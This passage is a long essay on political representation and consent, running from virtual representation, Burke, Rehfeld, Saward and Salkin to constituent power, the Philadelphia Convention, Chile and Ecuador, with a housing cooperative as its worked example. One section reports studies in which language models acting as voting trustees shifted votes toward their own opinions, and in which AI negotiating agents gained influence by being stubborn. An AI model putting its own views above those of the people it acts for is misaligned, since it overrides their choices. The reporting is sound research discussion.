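If a member of Parliament serves the whole nation, he seems to represent people who never voted for him. Eighteenth-century writers called this virtual representation. Burke later described it as a communion of interests and a sympathy in feelings between people and those who act in their name without being chosen by them. Thomas Whately, a Treasury official who helped draft the Stamp Act, used the idea in 1765 to defend taxing the American colonies. He argued that most people in Britain had no vote either, yet Parliament still represented them.

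The Massachusetts colonist James Otis replied that if large towns such as Manchester had no members of Parliament, they ought to have some. Daniel Dulany, a Maryland lawyer, granted that members could look after Britons without votes, because a tax that hurt those people would usually hurt voters and members as well. But he argued that a tax on Americans would spare British voters and might even reduce their own taxes. Burke agreed that virtual representation could not cover the American colonies. Writing about Irish Catholics in 1792, he added that it could not last anywhere without some actual representation to support it.

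Dulany's answer concerns interests, so it would lose its force if British and American interests coincided. The Stamp Act Congress, a meeting of delegates from nine colonies in October 1765, instead resolved that nobody could tax the colonists without their consent, given in person or through their representatives, and that they had no representatives in the House of Commons. On this view, Parliament would be giving away money that was not its own even if it taxed the colonists wisely.

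The colonists' two answers also differ for a subtenant in the cooperative, who has no vote. The subtenant and the leaseholder may well want the same thing on heating costs, since a high bill hurts them both. But a leaseholder who lives elsewhere loses nothing if the energy readings show when the subtenant goes to work. Under Dulany's answer, the leaseholder could therefore speak for the subtenant about the bills but not about the readings. Under the Congress's stricter answer, if the subtenant has a claim over the readings, the leaseholder cannot waive it even when their interests match.

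### Separating the questions

Burke defended two things together, a member's independent judgment and his duty to the whole nation, but a representative could accept either without the other. The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld argued in 2009 that the contrast between delegates and trustees runs together three questions:

- Does the representative aim at the good of everyone or only of a part?
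- Does the representative rely on their own judgment or on somebody else's?
- How responsive is the representative to sanctions, such as the threat of losing the next election?

If each of the three questions has two answers, there are eight types of representative. Burke's ideal member aims at the good of all, uses his own judgment and pays little attention to sanctions, while the standard delegate differs on all three points. The other six types are mixtures. For example, a board member might care only about the ground-floor residents who elected her, rely on her own judgment of what suits them, and ignore the next election because she is moving away. She uses her own judgment, as Burke wanted, but to serve the kind of local interest he wanted members to give up.

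Rehfeld's second question, whose judgment the representative follows, matters most for consent, because a chair who may act only on the members' judgment has no authority to consent for them until they have formed one. Her aim affects whether she is doing her job well, and sanctions help predict whether she will, but neither normally changes what she has the power to sign. Her aim could matter if the charter gave her power only for a specific purpose, such as keeping the building habitable.

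Elections can also connect representatives to voters in ways that the contrast between delegates and trustees leaves out. *Rethinking Representation* (Mansbridge, 2003) describes four forms of representation. In promissory representation, representatives make campaign promises, which they then keep or break. In anticipatory representation, they do what they expect voters to approve at the next election. In gyroscopic representation, they follow their own principles and common sense, and voters choose them because they already hold views the voters approve of. In surrogate representation, a legislator represents people outside their district, who cannot vote for or against them. This resembles virtual representation, although the people concerned usually have a representative of their own as well.

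Mansbridge thinks all four forms of representation can be legitimate, but that the usual test of accountability, whether representatives did what they promised their voters, suits only the first. The others need different tests, many of which concern the quality of deliberation and how the system works as a whole.

None of the four forms determines by itself whether a representative can bind anyone. Suppose the chair promised before her election never to sign for longer than five years, and the charter sets no limit. If she signs for thirty years, she has broken her promise, but the contract with the supplier is still binding. If she signs because she expects the members to be pleased by May, they have not thereby agreed, even if she is right. A gyroscopic chair can follow her own principles only within the powers the members gave her. A councillor from across the city who takes up the cause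 of the cooperative's subtenants can argue for them but cannot give up any of their claims.

### What each kind of "yes" requires

A delegate can consent to another party's terms only if the delegate's instructions cover them. Suppose the members tell the chair to sign for ten years at no more than nine cents a unit, and the supplier offers twelve years at eight cents. The members might be delighted with the offer, but the chair cannot accept it for them until they approve it.

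A trustee needs a grant of discretion that covers the matter. If the charter lets the chair buy heat on whatever terms she thinks best, she can accept the twelve-year offer immediately. The grant would not let her agree in the same contract to give the supplier each flat's energy readings, or convert the cooperative into a company, even if she sincerely believed that either would get a better price.

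A wise decision can lack authority. If a cooperative's delegate replaces its failing boiler against instructions, the decision may save everyone from a freezing winter, but the installer will have no contract with the cooperative unless the members later ratify it. Burke was right that a member of Parliament does not derive his judgment from his voters, but his power to act on that judgment in their name still needs a source.

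An outside party dealing with a delegate therefore needs to see the instruction and compare the terms with it. If the representative is a trustee, the outsider needs only to check that the subject falls within the authority granted, which is easier for the outsider but riskier for the members.

### AI trustees and their own opinions

Researchers have begun to test large language models in both roles. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, had four models vote on American policy questions for 100 invented people, whose biographies GPT-4o had written. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku, in versions that their makers have since replaced. Ten of the topics, such as immigration and the minimum wage, were contested, while experts largely agree on the other five, which included vaccination and carbon emissions.

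In the delegate condition a model simply predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee condition it scored, from 0 to 100, how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person in the short term and in the long term. The researchers then combined the scores, with a weight *α* on the short term and 1 − *α* on the long term, and counted whichever option came out higher as the vote. (In a second version the model scored six successive five-year periods, and later periods counted for less.)

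One invented voter, Maria, is a Republican manager who looks after her elderly parents. As her delegate, a Claude model voted against universal healthcare. As her trustee, it gave "yes" 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" 75 and 50. "Yes" therefore wins when

55*α* + 70(1 − *α*) > 75*α* + 50(1 − *α*),

which holds whenever *α* is below one half. Maria's vote changes if her trustee cares more about her later years than about the next few.

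The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion, with no voter in view. On the contested topics, trustee votes that favoured the long term moved toward that opinion:

| Model | Delegate votes matching the model's own view | Long-term trustee votes matching it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The shift varied widely between groups. Agreement with the model's view rose from 19% to nearly 62% among Republican profiles but fell slightly, from 92% to 86%, among Democratic profiles. It rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, and from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

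On the five topics where experts agree, trustee votes mostly moved toward the expert view. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from an average of 75% to nearly 100%. GPT-4o mini was the exception, since its votes on genetically modified food and tariffs depended on how the question was worded.

On the topics with expert agreement, the models' own opinions nearly always matched the experts', so a trustee that simply voted for what it already believed would have produced much the same result. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether AI trustees use good judgment on factual questions and are biased only on questions of value, or whether they vote for their own opinions on both. Maria doesn't exist, so no one could ask her whether the vote served her.

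These trustees also differ from Burke's. He wanted a member of Parliament to judge what was good for the whole nation, whereas the models judged what was good for one person at a time. Each of the 100 voters had a separate trustee, but the same model, with the same leanings, was behind all of them, so people who each grant discretion to their own AI may in effect be appointing a single trustee. Fulay and colleagues warn that widespread use of such trustees could concentrate power in the companies that supply the models.

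### AI delegates in a discussion

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that speak and vote on people's behalf. Each agent interviews a person about a policy and then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts the group's policy. The task was to divide a budget among four priorities, which for AI and privacy included consent for the use of personal data.

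The researchers first ran 5,947 discussions with simulated people and varied each agent's instructions. They measured influence by how close the group's budget came to the one the simulated person wanted. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 30, 30, 20 and 20, the allocations differ by 20 points in total. The score is 100 minus half of that difference, or 90.

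Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Exaggerating the numbers worked less well than stating them honestly. Agents that spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5 also had more influence, while those that ran on Mistral Large had less. Whether an agent argued from logic or from personal stories made no significant difference.

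This is a problem for delegates in particular. Two members of a cooperative may have equal claims and equally strong views, yet one may get more of what she wants because she told her agent to be stubborn. If everybody does this, it may stop working, but discussions will probably get longer and less pleasant.

The study with real people had 746 participants in the United States. Each tried three processes in random order: joining a discussion in person with four AI agents, sending an agent to speak for them, and giving their views to a single AI system that then wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part in person, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single system. Most participants preferred to take part themselves, although they rated sending an agent about as fair. No participant held a discussion with other humans, and opinion split evenly when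 the researchers asked them to compare such a discussion with sending an agent.

Participants generally thought that their agents had represented them accurately, and differences in accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. One participant complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part (15.4 percentage points on average) than when an agent spoke for them (13.9). Burke would have expected a difference in this direction, since an agent brings a view that the person formed before hearing the discussion.

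For consent, the compromises matter more than the ratings. A participant who tells her agent that data consent should get 40% of the budget has not agreed to 30% unless she also gave the agent discretion to settle for less, and an interview about what she wants does not show that she did. If the cooperative's 300 members sent agents to work out a policy on energy readings, and every agent accepted it, the chair would still need to know which households had allowed their agents to compromise.

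## Representatives made by an audience's acceptance

Delegates and trustees act for people who have chosen them, but others often treat someone as a group's representative even though the group had no say. Andrew Rehfeld's *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* (2006) builds a theory around such cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he identifies a representative simply as someone whom a relevant audience accepts as one. The audience decides who counts by its own "rules of recognition", which need not be democratic or just.

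One of Rehfeld's cases is a dictatorship's envoy at the United Nations. Her country's people never voted for her and may hate the man who sent her, but the other delegations count her vote as her country's. On his view she is its representative, and a critic should call her an undemocratic one. The relevant audience depends on what the representative is there to do. The United Nations affects the envoy's status if it refuses her credentials, but a passer-by who thinks she is a fraud does not.

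Another case is an organization that speaks for prisoners of war who did not choose it and may not know it exists. If the government holding them accepts it as their representative, the organization can complain about their food or ask for their letters.

Pitkin's symbols also depend on acceptance, but by people who feel something about them, while Rehfeld's audience may consist of indifferent officials. Rehfeld's theory usefully separates whether someone is a representative from whether they ought to be. But it uses the same word for representatives with very different powers. The envoy can cast a vote that counts as her country's, while the organization may only be able to talk. We can't tell from an audience's acceptance alone what either can concede on behalf of those it represents.

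### Claims that help to make a group

The political theorist Michael Saward pays more attention to what happens before an audience accepts anyone. Saward, in *Liminal representation*, treats representation as the product of claims that people make and of how others receive them. He divides such a claim into five parts, which *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* sets out and then revises. Suppose a resident of the cooperative writes to the heating supplier that a retired nurse on the second floor speaks for "the night workers", who want their energy readings kept private. The parts are:

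- the maker, who is the resident writing the letter;
- the subject, who is the nurse she puts forward;
- the object, which is "the night workers" as she describes them, a group with a single interest in privacy;
- the referent, which is the residents who work at night, however anyone describes them;
- the audience, which is the supplier.

The maker and the subject are often the same person, as when a party presents itself as the voice of the elderly.

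The night workers may have known one another only from the lift before the letter. If they hear about the letter, start to meet and adopt the name, the resident will have helped to create the group she was describing. Constructivists about representation think groups typically form this way, with their identity, interests and unity shaped partly by people's claims to represent them. Salkin (2024), in *Speaking for Others*, gives the example of gig workers, who may not see that they share interests until somebody speaks for them. But outsiders can also invent a group. People who "look Muslim" may have nothing in common except that others have classified them as such, and a good spokesperson for them would tell the audience that there is no such group.

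If constructivists are right, the supplier cannot check the resident's claim just by asking what the night workers wanted beforehand, since they may have had no shared view. This seems to give whoever makes the claim a lot of freedom. Fossen argues that constructivists confuse acting for someone with portraying them as something. When a lawyer represents her client before the court, the relation is between the two of them. When her closing statement represents him as an innocent bystander, the relation has three terms: the statement, the client, and what it portrays him as. Saward's scheme does not treat the third term separately, so Fossen adds it and calls it the characterization.

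The resident's letter therefore makes two claims, that the nurse speaks for the night workers and that the night workers want privacy. Either could be true without the other. One night worker might object to the nurse speaking for her, while another might welcome the nurse as spokesperson but gladly release his readings for a lower bill.

Fossen accepts that a portrayal can change the people it portrays. He imagines a self-conscious king who sees a portrait of himself looking majestic, gains confidence, and becomes majestic. This change depends on the king's own response, and admiration from visitors to the gallery would not be enough. Similarly, the night workers become a group only if they adopt the resident's description themselves, even if the supplier already believes it. Adopting it gives them a common cause but does not yet give the nurse any power to waive their claims.

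Fossen also defends Pitkin's view that the represented have priority over their representative. A representative may well influence what they want, but she must justify her actions by appeal to their interests, and they owe her no such justification.

### Representatives who did not volunteer

The political theorist Laura Montanaro studies representatives who appoint themselves. Her main example is Oxfam, the anti-poverty charity, which speaks for poor people who never elected it. She defends such representatives on democratic grounds, and one of her tests is whether they empower the people they speak for. She also points out that they may have to answer to someone even without elections. For example, people can criticise an organization or leave it, and its funders, supervisors and the courts can put pressure on it.

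Not everyone can use all these kinds of accountability. A donor in London can stop giving to Oxfam, but a farmer in Malawi whom it speaks for may have no way to complain. Saward doubts that purely self-appointed representatives exist, because nobody represents anyone until others recognise them as a representative. He also doubts that any representatives are appointed purely by others, since appointed representatives must still present themselves as fit for the role.

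Salkin gives the audience an even larger role. Her subject is the informal political representative, someone whom an audience treats as speaking or acting for others on matters of public concern, although no systematic procedure of election or selection gave them the job. Salkin lists four ways in which an audience confers this status:

- *Ascription*: it treats what the person says or does as though the group or its members had said or done it.
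- *Credibility conferral*: it treats the person as a credible source on the group's values, interests or preferences.
- *Testimonial reliance*: it relies on the person's word when trying to understand what the members want.
- *Invitation*: it asks the person to stand in for the members where their interests are at stake.

The housing officer who consulted one young mother did the first three of these things. He treated her as a credible source, relied on her answer and ascribed it to all the young families. Only ascription resembles taking her consent as theirs. Credibility and reliance concern what the audience believes about the families, and an invitation only lets someone join the discussion.

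A person accepted as a representative has that status only for a particular audience in a particular context. A council may treat a woman as speaking for her street while the local newspaper treats her as one annoyed resident. If she went to the meeting to complain on her own account, she may not know that the councillors took her to be speaking for everyone. Salkin says that an audience *conscripts* people who become representatives unwittingly, like this woman, or unwillingly.

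In *The Conscription of Informal Political Representatives*, Salkin (2021) argues that earlier theorists overlooked conscripted representatives because they assumed that a representative makes some choice. Montanaro's representatives appoint themselves, Saward's claim to represent others or have someone make that claim for them, and Rehfeld's accept the position once an audience offers it. Salkin grants that these theories might make room for conscripts, but says that none of the theorists recognises how much the difference between conscripts and other representatives matters.

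An audience's acceptance matters partly because the people it makes representatives, whom Salkin calls conscripts, can acquire duties. If councillors will decide about a playground based on what a woman says, she may have to describe her neighbours carefully or tell the council that she doesn't speak for them. Salkin argues that conscripts may refuse such duties if the audience chose them for demeaning reasons or if the burden would be too great, unless the group's need outweighs these objections.

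She also places duties on the audience, which may treat someone as speaking for a group only if it has concluded that:

1. it is reasonable to believe that the person knows enough to speak for the group in that context;
2. the person is willing;
3. the person has, or would have, the group's authorization;
4. there is no presumption against treating them in this way, or someone has rebutted it.

Salkin admits that these conditions are difficult to meet. The housing officer made no attempt to find out about the second or the third.

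The words "or would have" make the third condition suitable for deciding whom to listen to, but too weak for consent. A visitor who walks into a house without knocking wrongs the householder even if she would have let him in, because she has not actually done so. Exceptions, such as a doctor treating an unconscious patient, depend on there being no time to ask, but a heating supplier usually has weeks to do so.

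### Whether acceptance can give a power to consent

Salkin herself denies that acceptance gives anyone this power. In 2021 she wrote that "audience uptake", in which an audience takes one party to speak for another, "is not a form of authorization". She argued that people authorize someone by consciously conferring a power, whereas an audience can give someone influence without noticing. In her book she adds that informal representatives need the group's authorization to have normative powers over it, such as the power to make concessions.

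A speech by the Black educator Booker T. Washington at an exposition in Atlanta in 1895 shows why she cares about this. He told an audience of Black and white southerners that agitating for social equality was "the extremest folly", and he pledged to the white southerners "the patient, sympathetic help of my race". Many audiences, including President Theodore Roosevelt and even W. E. B. Du Bois, one of Washington's leading critics, treated him as the spokesman of Black Americans.

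Salkin distinguishes a de facto power to concede from a normative one. After Washington spoke, white politicians could act as though Black Americans had dropped the demand for equality, and this could do real damage whether or not he had any right to drop it. But a Black southerner who had not authorized him kept every claim she had before, and she could protest without breaking any promise.

In Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, an audience and the group it was dealing with picked the same spokesman. On the fourth day of the boycott of the city's segregated buses, the mayor asked a delegation, "Who is the spokesman?" Everyone looked at Martin Luther King Jr., and the mayor told him to make his statement. King said he had answered the people's call for a spokesman, and Salkin counts him as informally authorized. The mayor's question got King a hearing, but it could not have given him the power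 to commit the boycotters to the city's terms. If he had accepted terms without their authorization, they would have been free to continue the boycott.

A defender of acceptance could reply that authority can only come from people's practice. The cooperative's charter has no effect unless members, banks and courts treat the chair's signature as the cooperative's. Saward similarly argues that the standing of elected parliaments depends on people continuing to make and accept claims on their behalf, and he notes how quickly this standing collapsed in Egypt and Tunisia. The dictatorship's envoy can sign a treaty for her country because other states treat envoys as able to do so. If practice can create an envoy's power, it is not obvious why it couldn't create a similar power for the woman at the council meeting, once enough councils had treated her as a representative for long enough.

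This is right about how offices come to exist, but it doesn't follow that an audience gives someone authority by accepting them. Suppose the heating supplier mistakes the caretaker for the chair and accepts his signature. If acceptance were enough, the caretaker would have the power to sign, and the supplier would have made no mistake. In general, if believing that someone can consent for a group made it true, no audience could believe it falsely. Yet people are often fooled by forged letters and borrowed titles. The supplier also wants the permission, and if acceptance were enough, it could get permission from anyone it managed to believe had the authority to give it. The error is obvious with a single householder. If a visitor thinks she is waving him in when she is swatting a wasp, he has an excuse for entering but not her permission.

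Rehfeld's theory contains part of an answer, because his audience has to follow its own rules. If the supplier's rule is to deal with whomever the members elected, it broke the rule when it accepted the caretaker. A practice can therefore create an office even though people sometimes misidentify who holds it. But this works only because the rule refers to the members' election rather than the supplier's acceptance, so the authority comes from the members after all. If the supplier's rule is to deal with whoever answers the door, the caretaker satisfies it, and it is hard to see why 300 people should lose a claim under a rule they have never heard of.

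So it matters whose practice makes someone a representative. The members take part in the practice that creates the chair's office when they vote for her and pay the bills she signs for. In some cases, the law of agency even binds a company to a deal made by someone without actual authority, if the company's own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that she had it. An audience can then benefit from its mistake, but only because the group helped to cause it. If the supplier misled itself, it has at most a complaint against the caretaker. Hobbes similarly thought that feigned authority binds only the actor.

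The envoy is the hardest case for this view, since her country's people had no part in the practice that lets her sign. The treaty may still bind the state, because its dealings with other states follow rules that those states have made. This may be unfair to people who must later repay a dictator's loans. But even if it is fair, the envoy's power covers only what belongs to the state. If she announced that her people consented to the police reading their letters, the other delegations might well record it, but the police would still wrong each person whose letters they read. The prisoners' organization has no body like the state to bind. If it told the captors that the prisoners were willing to work in a mine, the captors' acceptance would not release them from any duty they owed to a prisoner who had not agreed.

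## The power to make a constitution and the powers it creates

The chair holds her office because the charter gives it to her and the members go along with it. Whoever made the charter couldn't have used a power that the charter confers. Political theorists call the power to make or replace a constitution *constituent power*. The offices and bodies that a constitution sets up and limits are *constituted powers*, and the cooperative's chair and board are small examples.

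*Constituent power and its institutions* (Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues, 2021) traces the first modern uses of the idea to the French Revolution, and particularly to Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman who published the pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* in January 1789. The Estates General was about to meet for the first time since 1614. If its three orders had one vote each, the clergy and nobility, about 200,000 people by Sieyès's count, could outvote everyone else in a country of twenty-six million. The commoners wanted each deputy to have a vote instead. The Estates General could hardly settle the dispute itself, because the result would depend on which voting method it used.

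### Why delegates cannot rewrite their own mandate

Sieyès imagined a political society forming in three stages. Isolated individuals first wish to unite, and that wish alone makes them a nation. They then discuss their needs and form a common will. Once they are too numerous and scattered to meet, they entrust part of that will to representatives. Only the government formed in this last stage needs a constitution. The nation existed before it, and no earlier authority could have given the nation a constitution.

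He concluded that no delegated power can "alter the conditions of its delegation". If the charter lets the chair spend up to $10,000 without asking, and she can raise the limit whenever she likes, she has no limit. The members could let her raise it to $20,000, but then $20,000 is her real limit. Pasquale Pasquino, a contributor to the exchange by Colón-Ríos and colleagues, similarly separates original constituent power from the "derivative" power to amend a constitution. The amending power is a constituted power, since the constitution sets out who may use it and how.

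Sieyès wanted the nation to send "extraordinary representatives" with a special mandate to settle the constitution. The existing rules would not bind them, partly because they had to decide on those very rules. They would stand in for the whole nation, for one purpose and a limited time, and could decide as a tiny nation would if it met in one place. He proposed that the 40,000 parishes, in groups of twenty or thirty, elect deputies who would choose others to go to Paris. He also wanted to keep the extraordinary representatives out of the legislature they were designing, in case they favoured a body they were about to join.

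In June 1789 the deputies of the Third Estate declared themselves the National Assembly and swore not to separate until France had a constitution, although their electors had sent them to an ordinary Estates General. In *Constituent Power*, Kalyvas calls the resulting assembly self-authorized. Sieyès could reply that it spoke for nearly all of the French, but by his own standard it also needed a special mandate.

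Sieyès's claim that a nation can never bind itself is weaker. He argued that a contract with oneself is empty because the same will can always release itself. But a nation, like a cooperative, has members who disagree. If a cooperative's charter requires two thirds of the members to approve a change, the rule protects the other third, and a bare majority that ignores it breaks its agreement with them. Sieyès himself insisted in a footnote that the social contract binds the associates to one another. The majority therefore owes a duty to the other members and cannot cancel it alone.

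### Lawson, Locke and Schmitt

An English version of the distinction is more than a century older. George Lawson, a Shropshire clergyman, published a refutation of *Leviathan* in 1657 and his own political theory, *Politica sacra & civilis*, three years later (MacLean 2011, *George Lawson and John Locke*). In the later work, he separated "real majesty", the community's power to create, alter or abolish a form of government, from "personal majesty", the power to govern under it. King, Lords and Commons jointly held only personal majesty. If they tried to change the constitution, Lawson thought, "they destroy that whereby they subsist". The community could give a parliament the job of designing a new government, but its members would then act as people trusted with that job and no longer as a parliament.

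Lawson wrote after a civil war in which one part of Parliament had excluded another, abolished the monarchy and acted in the people's name. He denied that it had any ordinary power to do so. But by "the people" he meant the "rational judicial party", which left out rebels, traitors and "malignant persons". This definition resembles the canonists' idea of the "sounder part" and has the same drawback, since each side in a civil war considers itself the rational one.

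John Locke also held that a community can outlive its government. If a legislature betrays its trust, power returns to the people, who may set up a new legislature. *John Locke's Second Treatise on Civil Government* distinguishes usurpation, which is exercising a power that somebody else has a right to, from tyranny, which is exercising a power that nobody can have a right to. A parliament that replaces the constitution without asking the people is usurping a power, since they had a right to use it themselves.

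The German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi Party, developed the idea in *Constitutional Theory* (1928). He defined a constitution as a people's basic decision about the form of its political existence, such as the decision to be a democracy, and called the separate articles only "constitutional laws". Germany's constitution at the time let two thirds of parliament amend it. Schmitt held that this power covered the articles but not the basic decision, so parliament could not lawfully vote to establish an absolute monarchy.

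That is a sensible limit on an amending power, although somebody has to decide which decisions are basic. Schmitt's account of constituent power is more worrying. He thought a people could exercise it by acclamation, with an assembled crowd shouting yes or no. A crowd can't draft a clause or choose among three, so whoever puts the question has most of the power. Napoleon took this further in 1804, when he became emperor and declared, "I am the constituent power." The French statesman François Guizot therefore had some reason to tell the Chamber of Deputies in 1842 that it was "insane" to suppose a second, constituent power alongside the constitutional ones. But if Guizot was right, nobody had the authority to create the constitutional powers.

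### The founding paradox

Before a group can authorize anyone, it has to be clear who belongs to it, how they vote and how many votes are enough. As the British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956, "the people cannot decide until somebody decides who are the people." A constitution settles these questions. If the founders got their authority from a group that was already organized, earlier rules must have organized it, and we can ask who authorized those rules. If the group was not organized, it could not have authorized the founders.

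Hobbes avoids the circle by having each person consent separately, but this binds only those who join. Sieyès tries to avoid it by saying that the nation exists by natural law and may express its will in any way it likes. Yet his own plan needed parishes, districts and a majority rule. Different procedures might give different answers, and somebody must still decide which answer was the nation's. Kalyvas finds a related tension in Sieyès, who describes constituent power as free of all legal form but also treats it as always exercised by representatives.

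One reply is that the founders need no authority in advance if the people ratify their work later. This fits ordinary agency law, under which a cooperative can adopt a contract that its chair had no power to sign. But a ratifying vote also needs rules, and in the exchange on constituent power, Joel Colón-Ríos points out that representatives usually organize referendums, choose the question and decide who may vote. He thinks a referendum can still express constituent power when it changes a constitution or gives a mandate to write a new one. Much then depends on who runs it. Guinea's military rulers had adopted a transitional charter that barred them from standing for office. In September 2025, after suspending leading opposition parties, they held a referendum on a constitution without that ban and announced that 89 per cent had voted yes.

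Another reply is that the old constitution's procedures can authorize the making of a new one, so there is already a list of voters and a rule for counting them. This is no more contradictory than a lease with a clause on how to end it. But the old rules may be what people object to. Sieyès complained that reform would be impossible as long as those who profited from abuses had a veto over it.

A third view treats the founding act as a claim, in roughly Saward's sense. The founders say "we, the people" before any such people has acted, and the people may later take up the claim or refuse it. The philosopher Jacques Derrida described the American Declaration of Independence as a signature that invents its signer. This view is probably the most accurate account of how many states began. It is less satisfactory as an account of consent, because people can take up a constitution by using its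 courts and paying its taxes when they have no practical alternative. On this view, the founders also lack authority when they act, which matters if they do something irreversible.

### The Philadelphia Convention

In 1787 the thirteen American states were joined under the Articles of Confederation. Any change to the Articles needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature. That February, Congress endorsed a convention at Philadelphia "for the sole and express purpose of revising the Articles". The delegates instead proposed a new constitution with a much stronger central government. It would take effect once conventions in nine states had approved it, but only among the states that ratified. Two of New York's three delegates went home early, complaining that the convention was exceeding its powers.

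James Madison, a leading delegate, answered the charge in *Federalist* 40, a newspaper essay of January 1788. Congress had asked for changes that would make the government adequate to the needs of the Union. Madison argued that if revising the Articles could not achieve this, the instruction to revise them should give way to that more important goal. He also claimed that the new constitution only expanded principles already in the Articles, which is a generous description. He admitted that the convention had departed from its commission on one point, ratification by nine states instead of thirteen, but he thought it absurd to let one state decide the fate of the other twelve.

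His better argument was that the delegates had enacted nothing. The constitution was "of no more consequence than the paper on which it is written" unless the people approved it, and their approval would wipe out any earlier irregularity. He added that somebody has to begin with an unauthorized proposal, since a whole people cannot spontaneously move together.

This works well for the states that ratified, because a proposal takes nothing from anyone and existing authorities handled most of the later steps. Congress forwarded the text without endorsing it, and state legislatures called the conventions. It works less well for North Carolina and Rhode Island, which had refused to ratify. Both had been entitled to keep the old confederation unless they agreed to change it, but it was gone once the new government began work without them in 1789. Rhode Island ratified in May 1790, by 34 votes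 to 32, days after the US Senate had passed a bill to cut off trade with it.

It is also unclear whose approval counted. Eva Marlene Hausteiner, in the exchange by Colón-Ríos and colleagues, argues that the people of a federal state have several layers, so constituent power must be exercised through more than one of them. The states voted separately in 1787–90, although the text they approved began "We the People of the United States". Most people in those states, including women and nearly all of the enslaved, had no vote on it.

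### Chile and Ecuador

Chile's attempt to replace its constitution addressed many of these complaints. The existing constitution dated from 1980, during the military dictatorship of Augusto Pinochet. After mass protests in 2019, Congress amended it to allow for a replacement. In October 2020, 78 per cent of voters supported having a new constitution, and in May 2021 they elected a convention of 155 members to write it. Election rules guaranteed near-equal numbers of women and men and reserved 17 seats for indigenous peoples.

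The amendment required two thirds of the convention to approve each provision, forbade the convention to claim sovereignty for itself, and left final approval to the voters. Some members objected to these limits, arguing that a constituent power could not be bound by Pinochet's constitution. Sieyès might have agreed. But the same amendment had created their seats, and voters had elected them under its terms.

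On 4 September 2022 about 62 per cent of Chilean voters rejected the convention's draft constitution. The convention had resembled the country in sex and ancestry far more than most legislatures do, but descriptive representation does not show that the people represented agree with their representatives. In La Araucanía, where many Mapuche people live, roughly 74 per cent voted no, but most residents of the region are not Mapuche, so we can't infer from this how the Mapuche voted. Voting was voluntary when Chileans elected the convention, and little more than 40 per cent took part. It was compulsory in the 2022 referendum and turnout was about 86 per cent, so many of those who voted on the draft had not voted in the election for the convention.

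For the second attempt, Congress set limits on what the new constitution could contain and appointed 24 experts to write a preliminary text. Voters then elected a smaller council, in which the right had a majority. On 17 December 2023, voters rejected the council's draft too, by about 56 per cent to 44.

These results support Madison's view that a convention only proposes. The 78 per cent who voted to begin the process had not agreed to accept its result, just as members who ask their chair to look for a new heating supplier haven't agreed to the supplier she finds. The two refusals are harder to interpret. The constitution of 1980, much amended, remains in force, but most voters in 2020 wanted to replace it, and rejecting a particular replacement doesn't amount to approving the existing constitution.

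Ecuadorians refused at an earlier stage. Their 2008 constitution allows a constituent assembly only if voters first approve one in a referendum, and requires a second referendum on the assembly's text. In September 2025 President Daniel Noboa tried to send the first question straight to the electoral authorities, without prior review by the Constitutional Court. The court suspended his decree, then let a later version go ahead. On 16 November more than 60 per cent voted against calling an assembly. Noboa's supporters could ask why a court created by the constitution should control access to the power that made that constitution. But the court checked only that the question reached voters in the way the existing rules required, and left the decision on a new constitution to them.

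### Whether the board can consent to the charter's end

In request (c), the outside party asked the cooperative to become a company. If the charter has no provision for conversion, the board's power to run the cooperative doesn't include the power to abolish it. If the board agreed to the conversion anyway, it would usurp, in Locke's sense, a power that belongs to the members. The chair has no authority to agree either, since she can't sign anything the board couldn't approve.

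Suppose instead that the charter says the board "may amend this charter". The board could presumably move the annual meeting from May to June. Conversion into a company would probably replace one vote per member with one vote per share, so a few people who bought up shares could choose the board. Schmitt would call this a new constitution rather than an amendment. Baldus's rule against a proctor giving away his sender's property also suggests that the power to amend doesn't cover conversion. The members could still grant that power expressly, as Lawson thought a community could, by adding the words "including its conversion into a company". The outside party should look for such words before relying on the board's approval.

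A charter, or the law under which the members adopted it, is more likely to leave conversion to the members. If it requires two thirds of all 300, 200 votes are enough to end the charter by its own procedure. The founding paradox has little force here, because the cooperative has a membership list and an existing legal system, and a new nation may have neither. The board can still negotiate the terms, draft the plan and call the meeting, much as the Philadelphia delegates did, but its "yes" means only that it will recommend the plan. If the three board members expect to become paid directors of the company, Sieyès's advice applies, and the members would do better to appoint a separate committee whose members cannot take those jobs.

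The hardest case is one where neither the charter nor the law provides for conversion and 200 of the 300 members want it. The Philadelphia Convention's solution was to bind only the states that ratified. The 200 could form their own company, but they could not take the building and the boiler, so they would need the other 100 to agree to the conversion or accept payment to leave.

Even a valid vote to convert may leave some rights unchanged. The body owns the boiler, so 200 members acting under a two-thirds rule could transfer it to the company. But if each member individually holds the right to live in her flat, the same vote could not take that right from her unless she had accepted that possibility when she joined.

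## What kind of person a corporation is

The boiler belongs to the cooperative before the conversion and to the company afterwards, and no member owns a piece of it at either time. The owner is a corporation, which lawyers count as a legal person. *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (Dewey, 1926) starts from a definition by the English legal historian F. W. Maitland, who called a corporation a "right-and-duty-bearing unit". A corporation cannot marry, but many legal statements about *x* and *y*, such as "The supplier owes the cooperative $400", hold whether *x* and *y* are two people, two corporations or one of each.

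Lawyers agree on that much. They have long disagreed about what the word "person" refers to when it covers a corporation, and they have given four main answers:

- On the fiction theory, only human beings are really persons, and a corporation is a person only in the law's way of speaking.
- On the concession theory, a corporation exists and has powers only because the state has granted them.
- On the real-entity theory, an organized group exists as a unit, with a will of its own, before the law recognizes it.
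- On the contract theory, a corporation is just its members and the agreements they have made with one another.

### Fictions and grants

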